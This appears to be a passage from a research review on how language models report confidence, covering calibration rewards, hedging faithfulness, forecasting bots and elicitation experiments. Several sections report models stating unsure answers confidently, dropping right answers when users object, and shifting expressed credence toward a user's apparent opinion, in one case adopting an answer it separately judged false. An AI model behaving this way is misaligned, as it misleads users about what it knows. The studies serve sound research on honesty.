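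In reports on its own models, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Abstention also amounts to a credence report, though one with only two levels. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. That looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a change in what the model knows, but someone who used abstentions to track a model's doubt could easily confuse the two.

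### Why a scoring rule can train an honest number

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* attributes overconfidence to this reward, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The reward also ignores the model's stated confidence, so a model with a 0.6 chance of being right about the bridge's date earns 0.6 points on average whether it states a confidence of 0.60 or 0.95.

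Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting the Brier penalty from it. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. Let p be the true chance that the answer is right, and q the confidence the model states. A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², so the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying out the bracket gives p − 2pq + q². The expected reward is therefore 2pq − q², which can also be written as

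p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true chance, p, which earns it p². For the bridge, where p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 and stating 0.95 earns about 0.24. Small errors reduce the reward very little, so stating 0.5 still earns 0.35.

The formula also rewards the model for giving its best answer. If 1907 has a 0.6 chance of being right and 1911 a 0.2 chance, a model that states its confidence honestly earns an average of 0.36 with the first date and 0.04 with the second. The Brier penalty alone wouldn't have this effect. A model that answered 1907 with an honest confidence of 0.6 would lose 0.24 points on average, while one that answered "the year 3000" with a confidence of zero would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that training on calibration alone can produce this behavior.

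Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty has no upper limit. A model that answers 1907 and honestly reports 0.6 then loses 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.6 it gains on average for being right, so "the year 3000" again scores higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for bounded scores if the reward for a right answer is large enough relative to the penalty.

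The proof is about what the reward favours and doesn't guarantee that a model can estimate its own chances. The "true chance" is the chance that the grader accepts the answer. In the main experiment the grader accepted only exact matches with the reference text, so a model that wrote a correct answer in an unusual form would learn to lower its confidence in it.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions, which left the answers uncertain. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

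| Method | Accuracy, similar questions | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the stated confidence didn't rank the answers at all, and on unfamiliar datasets it was worse calibrated than before training. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On the other datasets the calibration error was still large (an ECE of 0.21), so a developer couldn't assume that a model trained to state its confidence on one kind of question would be well calibrated on another.

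The classifier in the third row is a second copy of the model, trained only to judge whether answers are right, so a developer can use it without changing the answering model. It came close to RLCR on both sets of questions, but the developer has to run two large models.

The reward improved calibration more than reflection did. RLCR has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis, its ECE on the similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. A variant for mathematics first learned from uncertainty analyses written by another model. It had the best calibration on mathematical problems, but its accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for plain RLCR.

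Guo and colleagues used the same reward formula and got a similar improvement. On their factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and a separate figure for the overconfidence gap fell from 0.523 to 0.045. The starting gap can't simply be average confidence minus accuracy over all the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than that difference, so the ECE figures are safer to compare with other studies. The share of wrong answers to which the model gave a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6 percent before training to 3.9 percent afterwards.

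Their other model, which learned to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, is harder to assess. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. In a separate test, the marker and a small classifier together triggered a document search for 88 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 15 percent before training. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 28.5 percent, but much of that gain may come from formatting. The grader looked for a final line beginning "Answer:", which the untrained model produced only 59 percent of the time and the trained model almost always. If the grader counted missing lines as wrong, the untrained model was right roughly 30 percent of the time when it did produce the line, and the training didn't make it more knowledgeable.

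Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows that this kind of training can fail. Cacioli preregistered the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The plan was to ask the model each of 2,000 training questions ten times, convert the number of correct replies into a target between 5 and 95 percent, and train the model to state that target. Only questions on which the model's most common answer was right were kept, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. The experiment failed by the preregistered criteria. After training, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 percentage points.

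The filter caused the problem by removing the questions Gemma usually missed. Gemma answered most questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so nearly every remaining training target was 95 percent, and the model had hardly any examples of low confidence to learn from. When Cacioli put the 893 excluded questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance. This second result was unplanned, and Cacioli labels it exploratory.

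Even the repaired model used almost only two confidence levels. It stated 5 percent for half its answers, of which 22 percent were right, and 95 percent for nearly all the others, of which 77 percent were right. A developer could relabel the two levels as 22 and 77 percent to get a crude but usable report. But accuracy had again fallen by about 7.5 points, so the training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

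### Forecasts of events nobody yet knew

Most of these tests have an answer key, and a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Questions about future events avoid this problem. A program forecasting them also has no user to please, so it only has to give its credence. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots built on language models give probabilities for events such as a company filing for a stock market listing by a certain date. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It then combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median.

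In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question on Metaculus' scoring system, where zero means equal performance. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions, and Metaculus gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a deficit of 4.87 to a lead of 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer gap of 0.26 points. Neither 2026 difference was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a different benchmark in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records). In summer 2026, four of the ten Metaculus professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

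These scores show that software built on language models can produce probabilities about as good as those of skilled people on questions where memorized answers don't help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models have no usable credences to report. The scores depend on knowledge of the world as well as calibration, so they don't show how well calibrated the bots are.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports, though, that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which share a much simpler design. They give the model a summary of the news, have it describe how the event might and might not happen, and then ask for a probability. One of them came first in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten and only one reached the top twenty. The winners also consulted more sources of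 information, so recalibration can't fully explain their lead.

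## Studies of whether hedges match the model's confidence

Chat assistants rarely state a percentage, so users mostly learn of an assistant's doubt from its hedges. Researchers use the term faithful calibration for the match between how sure an answer sounds and how sure the model is by some internal measure, whether or not the answer is right. If a model says a bridge opened in 1907 every time someone asks, "It opened in 1907" is a faithful answer even if the bridge opened in 1911.

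### How the score works

The usual measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* A second language model acts as judge. It splits an answer into assertions and rates how decisive each one sounds, meaning the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. The first model then answers the same question 20 more times. Its confidence in an assertion is the share of those new answers that don't contradict it. The score is one minus the average gap between the two:

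F = 1 − (1 / n) × Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here n is the number of assertions, dec is decisiveness and conf is confidence. Suppose an assistant writes "The bridge crosses a canal, and I think it opened in 1907." None of the 20 new answers contradicts the claim about the canal, but 8 give another year, so the confidences are 1 and 0.6. If the judge rates the decisiveness of the two assertions at 1 and 0.65, the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.05, and the score is 0.975. Without "I think", the second gap grows to 0.4 and the score falls to 0.8.

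A score of 0.8 is high for an answer that hid a good deal of doubt, and a plain average over many questions would have the same problem. If a model never hedges, its average score equals its average confidence, so a model that is usually confident would score well without ever expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and weight the bins equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, because the binned confidences average 0.5, while a model whose hedges perfectly match its confidence scores 1.

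They treat 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. That is correct for a model that is always decisive, or one that switches at random between total certainty and flat denial. Other unrelated wording can do better. If every assertion has the same decisiveness d, and answers fill all the bins evenly, the score is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

This gives 0.5 when d is 1 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. An assistant that put "it's possible that" before every claim would score 0.75 without telling users which claims to doubt. A score in the 0.70s is therefore not enough by itself to show that the hedges vary with the model's confidence.

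### Turning phrases into probabilities

To rate decisiveness, researchers have to ask readers what probability they take a phrase to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychology studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. On average, people put "very likely" at 0.853, "likely" at 0.655 and "I think" at 0.63.

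Looking up single phrases ignores the rest of the sentence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports ratings of 10,000 whole sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, by five paid workers per sentence, and a small model trained to predict those ratings. The model's typical error (root mean square) was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 following the judging instructions of Yona and colleagues. The choice of judge can change a faithfulness score considerably. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human ratings of hedged answers and found a correlation of 0.21 for the original instructions and 0.67 for its own setup.

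Readers also differ more than averages show. The sentence-rating study gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably put at 30 percent and another at 70. Its data understate this spread because the researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean for each confidence level, about 12,800 of 50,000. This rule removed careless workers, but it must also have removed honest disagreement, so the 7-point error applies to readers who already roughly agree.

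Duan and colleagues' study compares the values of hedging phrases for models and people. The researchers chose GPT-4o's values to best predict whether its own answers to science questions were right when they contained each phrase. "Very likely" got 0.355, far below the human value of 0.853. This figure measures how reliable the answers were, not whether GPT-4o understands "very likely" as about one chance in three. It probably rests on few examples, since "likely" got exactly zero, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got 0.355.

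Duan and colleagues report a broader and more convincing result. On school mathematics problems, the confidence values people assign to GPT-4o's hedges ranked its right and wrong answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. A reader who took the hedges at their ordinary meaning would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Values fitted to the model's own record raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

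### What prompting achieves

Models rarely hedge unless asked to. Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models in 2024. Under a standard prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express doubt. The wording of the request made little difference. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for the best current models, so newer models' hedges still don't reliably match their confidence.

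In MetaFaith, a language model drafts a system prompt that tells the assistant it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.75 with this method, up from 0.57 with a simple request. Prompts with the hedging examples but without the claim of self-awareness reached 0.68 to 0.69. Across the four models compared, the examples alone produced between half and about four fifths of the gain.

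The MetaFaith paper found that its method left accuracy largely unchanged, but a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers lists lower accuracy as a drawback. Human judges preferred MetaFaith answers 83 percent of the time over answers from a model simply asked to hedge. This is good evidence that the method hedges better than a simple instruction does, but not that people would prefer its answers to ordinary ones without hedges.

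Liu and colleagues also tried methods designed to match confidence to correctness. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering, cut faithfulness scores to between 0.17 and 0.29. Temperature scaling, a numerical correction, raised some scores and lowered others. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that improves how well a model's confidence matches its correctness will also improve how well its hedges match its confidence.

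Prompted hedges can still be a useful guide to correctness, sometimes a better one than a stated number. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared the two on SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hedge, its hedges had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.49 for its stated percentages. GPT-5 showed the reverse, with 0.53 for hedges and 0.72 for numbers. Both models date from 2025, and current ones could give different results. But these results count against any general rule that a model's credence reports are more accurate than what it says in conversation.

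### What fine-tuning achieves

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains a model to hedge without being prompted. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each training question ten times and measured how far the answers agreed. They matched that level of agreement to a phrase, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90. They had another model work the phrase into the answer, then trained the first model on the results. The method doesn't need correct answers to the training questions, because it teaches the model to describe how much its own answers agree without changing what it knows.

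These are the PopQA scores for both methods. The two studies used different judges, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Method | Model | Ordinary prompt | Simple request to hedge | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72–0.73 |
| MetaFaith prompt | GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| MetaFaith prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
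| Fine-tuning | Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning | OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Most of these scores are no higher than the 0.75 a model would get by attaching "it's possible" to every answer. But there is good evidence that the tuned 13B model's hedges carry information about its confidence. Eikema and colleagues published how often it used each phrase, and those frequencies imply that shuffling the phrases at random among its answers would lower its score from 0.78 to about 0.63, taking the midpoint of each phrase's range. The model also kept most of its gain on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, scoring 0.76 and 0.77.

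Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with the ordinary prompt, and 3.0 to 6.6 points lower than when the untuned model was asked to hedge. The grader only checked whether a correct answer appeared in the text, so some of the larger gap may come from longer answers that mentioned more names.

The loss of helpfulness is easier to see in the answers. The 13B model labelled 34 percent of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20 percent "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. If the bridge model gave 1907 in one answer out of twenty, the same table would produce "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1907." That answer scores well, but it is unhelpful and may be false, because scattered guesses aren't evidence against any particular year. A person in the same position would say "I don't know" or "my best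 guess is 1907, but I'm really not sure."

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a number instead of hedges. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, 0.03 above the version with hedges, and the gap on the other two sets was 0.02 or less. By this measure, hedges work almost as well as numbers, at least on short factual questions.

### Whether models have their own meanings for hedges

A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it always used "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.8, a developer could read the word as 0.8. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, estimated by resampling, across the sentences that contained it. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's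 confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set, so a table of meanings learned on trivia would be unreliable for mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all went with nearly the same confidence (the standard deviation between them was only 8 percent of their mean). This makes low errors easy to achieve, and it means a reader can learn little from which phrase the model uses.

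Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, the presence of a hedge is more informative than which hedge it is. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

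Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and the phrases became harder to tell apart in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29 to 13 percent of the mean. This strengthens the suspicion that such prompts raise faithfulness scores partly by adding moderate hedges everywhere. The prompts may still make an overconfident assistant less misleading, but they are less useful for helping users decide which claims to check.

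### Starting from a number

A model may hedge poorly because it doesn't draw on its own confidence as it writes, or because it can't match words to probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the second cause by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of some risk, such as a flood, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely it was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The calibration score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model keeps the phrases in the right order and uses the full range.

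GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input, and scored 0.96 on likelihood. Its choices were within 0.08, on average, of the values experts attach to those phrases. Most of the other models, largely small open ones, were fairly consistent but chose badly. If GPT-5.4's hedges in conversation still don't match its confidence, its vocabulary for likelihood isn't the reason.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models used phrases like "somewhat certain" regardless of the data, even when the researchers explicitly stated the relevant figures. A different definition of certainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. The distinction between likelihood and certainty matters to users because a probability of 0.60 based on two conflicting archives is firmer than one based on a hunch. Reporting only a credence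 of 0.60 also omits this difference.

Two recent systems produce a number first and turn it into words afterwards. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to put a confidence score on every sentence, with rewards for matching its resampled confidence as well as for accuracy and calibration. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are. When an attempt is more faithful than average, its faithfulness advantage is multiplied by 1 + Z, where

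Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

so attempts with good self-assessment count for up to twice as much. Another model then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores and the audience. The researchers report that accuracy held up and that the self-assessment step improved results by up to 63 percent over standard reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those of the strongest rival method 96 percent of the time on average, for qualities including naturalness and helpfulness.

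Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust the hedging in a model's answers without changing the model. Their system estimates confidence from an answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement between samples, and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. It then searches a list for the hedges whose meaning is closest to the corrected estimate, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. The list records the average and spread of readers' interpretations of each hedge, so the system can tell which hedges readers agree on.

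This reduced calibration error by up to 58 percent, and sample agreement worked best as the starting signal. Letting the rewriting model choose its own hedges based on the corrected estimate worked less well. Yeh and colleagues also report up to a 66 percent improvement in "faithfulness", by which they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, not how well the hedges match the model's own confidence. The study used three small language models in place of human readers, so the gains still need to be confirmed with people.

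### What this means for a single voice

The case for a single calibrated register is stronger than ordinary assistants' behaviour suggests. Fine-tuning has made small models' hedges match their confidence on short factual questions, although accuracy fell modestly. The tuned models don't need a numerical confidence score when they answer. Where this works, users have much less need for a second register.

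Eikema and colleagues trained models to match their hedges to their confidence, but tested them only on short replies that nearly always made a single claim. They say that longer answers and dialogue, where a second register would help most, remain an open question. They also started from models that had already been trained as assistants, and didn't test whether further training on what users like could remove the hedges again.

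The methods with the best evidence also need a separate confidence estimate, as DeVilling's candid voice would. Eikema and colleagues used one to choose the training phrases, and both rewriting systems need one for every answer. A good faithfulness score doesn't show that this estimate is accurate.

Even if a model chooses its hedges perfectly, some readers will take "I believe" to mean 30 percent confidence and others 70. This hardly matters for a photo caption, but someone deciding whether to pay for an archive search would be better served by seeing the model's confidence as a percentage.

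## Elicitation experiments on whether there is one credence to report

A percentage beside an answer appears to measure a degree of confidence inside the model. If the model has no such degree of confidence, the 0.60 for the bridge date could still be well calibrated, because calibration only compares numbers with outcomes. But the number couldn't be honest or dishonest, because there would be no degree of confidence to compare it with.

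### What would make a credence report true

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, first ask whether researchers who say a model is 75 percent confident mean it literally, and conclude that most do. Researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, and this distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own.

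Whether models have credences depends on what a credence is. Behaviourists treat it as a way to summarize an agent's choices, while mentalists treat it as a real state that, together with the agent's preferences, causes those choices. Keeling and Street apply the mentalist standard because researchers cite a model's confidence to explain how it processes a question. The best argument they find is that credences might explain some of what models can do. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may just be exploiting statistical patterns in language. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

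Even if models have credences, current methods may not reveal them. A model states its confidence by randomly sampling tokens from a weighted distribution, so it could have given a different number. This randomness alone is a weak objection, since a thermometer with slightly varying readings still measures temperature, and Keeling and Street accept that many repeated answers might be more informative than one.

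However, how often a model repeats an answer depends on the temperature the user sets, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If a model gives 1907 a probability of 0.6 and 1911 a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, then lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so 1907 comes up 69 percent of the time. The agreement rate rises by nine points although the model hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but add that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should equal a credence in it.

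Token probabilities are assigned to words, so a researcher needs a rule for converting them into a credence in a claim. Suppose that after "Did the bridge open in 1907?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, other words for yes 0.10, words for no 0.20, "Probably" 0.20 and irrelevant words 0.10. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.40, and adding its synonyms gives 0.50. Dividing that by the total for yes and no words gives 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. This last rule ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the probability of the word with the probability it expresses. Rewording the question changes all these figures.

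Economists avoid some of these difficulties with human subjects by paying them according to the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model can't receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. Training a model with a Brier reward, as Damani and colleagues did, attaches consequences to the number it reports, but it also changes the model whose credence the researcher wanted to measure.

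### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence behaves like an estimate of being right. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then separately rates its confidence, either by choosing one of ten labelled classes or giving a number from 0 to 100. The prompt doesn't mention withholding answers. In the second phase, the model sees its earlier answer and either commits to it, so that a fictitious user sees it, or abstains, so that the user sees "I don't know".

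Kumaran first ran GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B without reasoning. Each model answered four-option factual questions and ten-option science questions, giving eight combinations of model and question type. The models abstained on 6 to 83 percent of questions, and always more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. The gap in the table is the AUROC for predicting the decision to abstain minus the AUROC for predicting correctness, on the same questions.

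| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |
| Labelled class | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |

Token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness. The stated ratings were much better at predicting what the model would do. (The last median leaves out Gemma 4 on the science questions, where it answered 100 more than 98 percent of the time.)

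A gap like this could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 70 and gives the rest. Its ratings then perfectly predict whether it gives an answer, but they can't perfectly predict whether the answer is right. Even with ideal calibration, 40 in 100 of the answers rated at 60 are wrong.

To test this simple account, Kumaran used token-probability confidence as the best available measure of the evidence for an answer and removed the part of each rating that it could predict. If a rating were only that evidence plus random noise, the remainder should predict nothing. For the labelled ratings, the remainder still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In several combinations the AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, so a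 lower remainder went with more right answers as well as more abstention. When the part that the ratings could predict was instead removed from token-probability confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

This rules out the explanation that the model applies a threshold to answer evidence plus noise that affects only the one report. It is less decisive against a stable mistake, where the model misjudges a question the same way in both phases. The misjudgement would then affect both its rating and its decision but have no connection with whether the answer is right. A person with a sincere but mistaken belief behaves the same way. Kumaran acknowledges that a subjective estimate needn't match the truth to count as confidence, and describes the rating as a sign of how ready the model is to stand behind its answer.

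The result didn't depend on the second prompt's cautious wording, since a neutral prompt produced the same pattern. It also held for four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on) across four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. Labelled confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of +0.16. The ratings kept a median of 87 percent of their power to predict the decision after Kumaran removed both correctness and token-probability confidence from them.

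Token probabilities lost their advantage on these models. The stated rating predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both signals. The answer token's probability reflects little of a reasoning model's doubt, as Damani and colleagues also argued. A developer therefore can't conclude from the first four models that token probabilities are always the truer measure of credence.

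### Four signals in one conversation

A user's follow-up message can change both a model's answer and its confidence. *Not One Belief* separates what the user does in that message (ask again, agree or object) from whether the message contains an answer. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong before the follow-up.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
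|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Bare disagreement made the model abandon most of its right answers and corrected few of its wrong ones. When the user stated an answer, that answer accounted for most of the effect, whether or not the user also objected. (In 15 cases, the model was scored as losing a right answer after the user objected and stated that same right answer, but most of these are automatic scoring errors.) Tentative wording made little difference. "I think it's" followed by the right answer still corrected many errors, and "I think you might be off" corrected very few.

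The study tracked four confidence signals through the same conversations. The next table shows the average change in each signal from the first answer to the second. Likelihood is the average token probability of the answer. The researcher fitted the probe to the model's first answers and didn't adjust it afterwards.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
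| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user asked the model to answer again, its measured confidence fell, rose or stayed almost the same, depending on the signal. *Not One Belief* rightly concludes that signals which respond to different messages can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence, though one of them still might be. Likelihood naturally rises when a model repeats words already in the conversation. P(True) barely changed when the user only asked again, as a credence should when there is no new evidence. It also predicted correctness most consistently. After users objected and suggested a wrong answer, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 before, while likelihood's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

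When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one under that pressure, P(True) dropped by about 0.85 on average. The model had apparently adopted an answer that it judged to be false when asked separately. If so, the user changed what the model said much more than what it took to be true, and a separate report would have exposed the difference.

The model also revealed hidden doubt when the user invited it to abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94 percent of the 81 errors it had just repeated, but also on 62 percent of the right answers it had kept, so abstention was a crude signal.

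The experiments used small models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and only some of the later tests included a 32-billion-parameter model. Stated confidence fell across all message types only on Qwen2.5-7B, and on Phi-4 it rose. The probe's tendency to rise on repeated errors held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not on the other four models checked. Both original preregistered hypotheses failed. One predicted that stated confidence would rise under misleading pressure, but it fell. The comparison of signals is therefore exploratory, and only the finding that they disagree carries over to other models.

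The finding about stated answers is better supported. In every full-size model-dataset combination the study kept, telling the model the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with it. In two preregistered replications on four models, each message that didn't state an answer corrected fewer than 15 percent of the repeated errors under the planned scoring.

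### How the user and the question move the number

A user's apparent opinion can shift the first answer as well. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had language models write 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims. Some prompts sounded sceptical and others credulous, and the researchers screened out any that offered new evidence. Two judge models then estimated the credence each prompt and each answer expressed, based on what bet on the claim its writer would consider fair.

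For each claim, the researchers fitted a line

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

where v is the credence the user seems to have, c is the credence the answer expresses, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). They averaged β over the claims and multiplied it by 100. A score of 0 means the answer ignores the user's opinion, and a score of 100 means it moves as far as the user does.

In August 2026, the scores in conversation were 1 for Claude Fable 5, 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 28 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A score of 28 corresponds to a slope of 0.28. If GLM-5.2 would express a credence of 0.60 in a claim to a neutral user, it would express about 0.50 to a user who seems to believe the claim at 0.2 and about 0.69 to one who seems to believe it at 0.8. Fable 5 would stay within 0.01 of 0.60 for both users.

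All 18 models shifted more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. In one such task, a doctor asks for a report in favour of discharging a patient because the symptoms "clearly" show no serious risk. The researchers counted only tasks whose outcome depended on whether the claim was true. Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. At a slope of 0.70, the same two users would get answers that express credences of 0.36 and 0.80.

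The judges' estimates of the answers correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, and changing the judge mostly didn't affect how the models ranked. The size of the scores is less certain, since one judge used alone gave instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. A low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, because a model that never changed its position would also get one.

The scores measure the confidence a model expresses in its prose, so they don't show whether its credence changes too. Asking for a report instead of an answer probably discourages the model from voicing its doubt about a medical claim. It would be odd if the request made it surer of the claim. Separate credence reports could settle the matter, but Botas and colleagues didn't collect them. If those credence reports stayed at 0.60 while the prose moved between 0.36 and 0.80, the credence would be stable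 and the prose would be misrepresenting it.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had each model read a short description of a scene and estimate the probability of a statement about it. In a separate call, the model estimated the probability again with one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The extra sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model gave either one probability or five probabilities with weights, which Jhang averaged.

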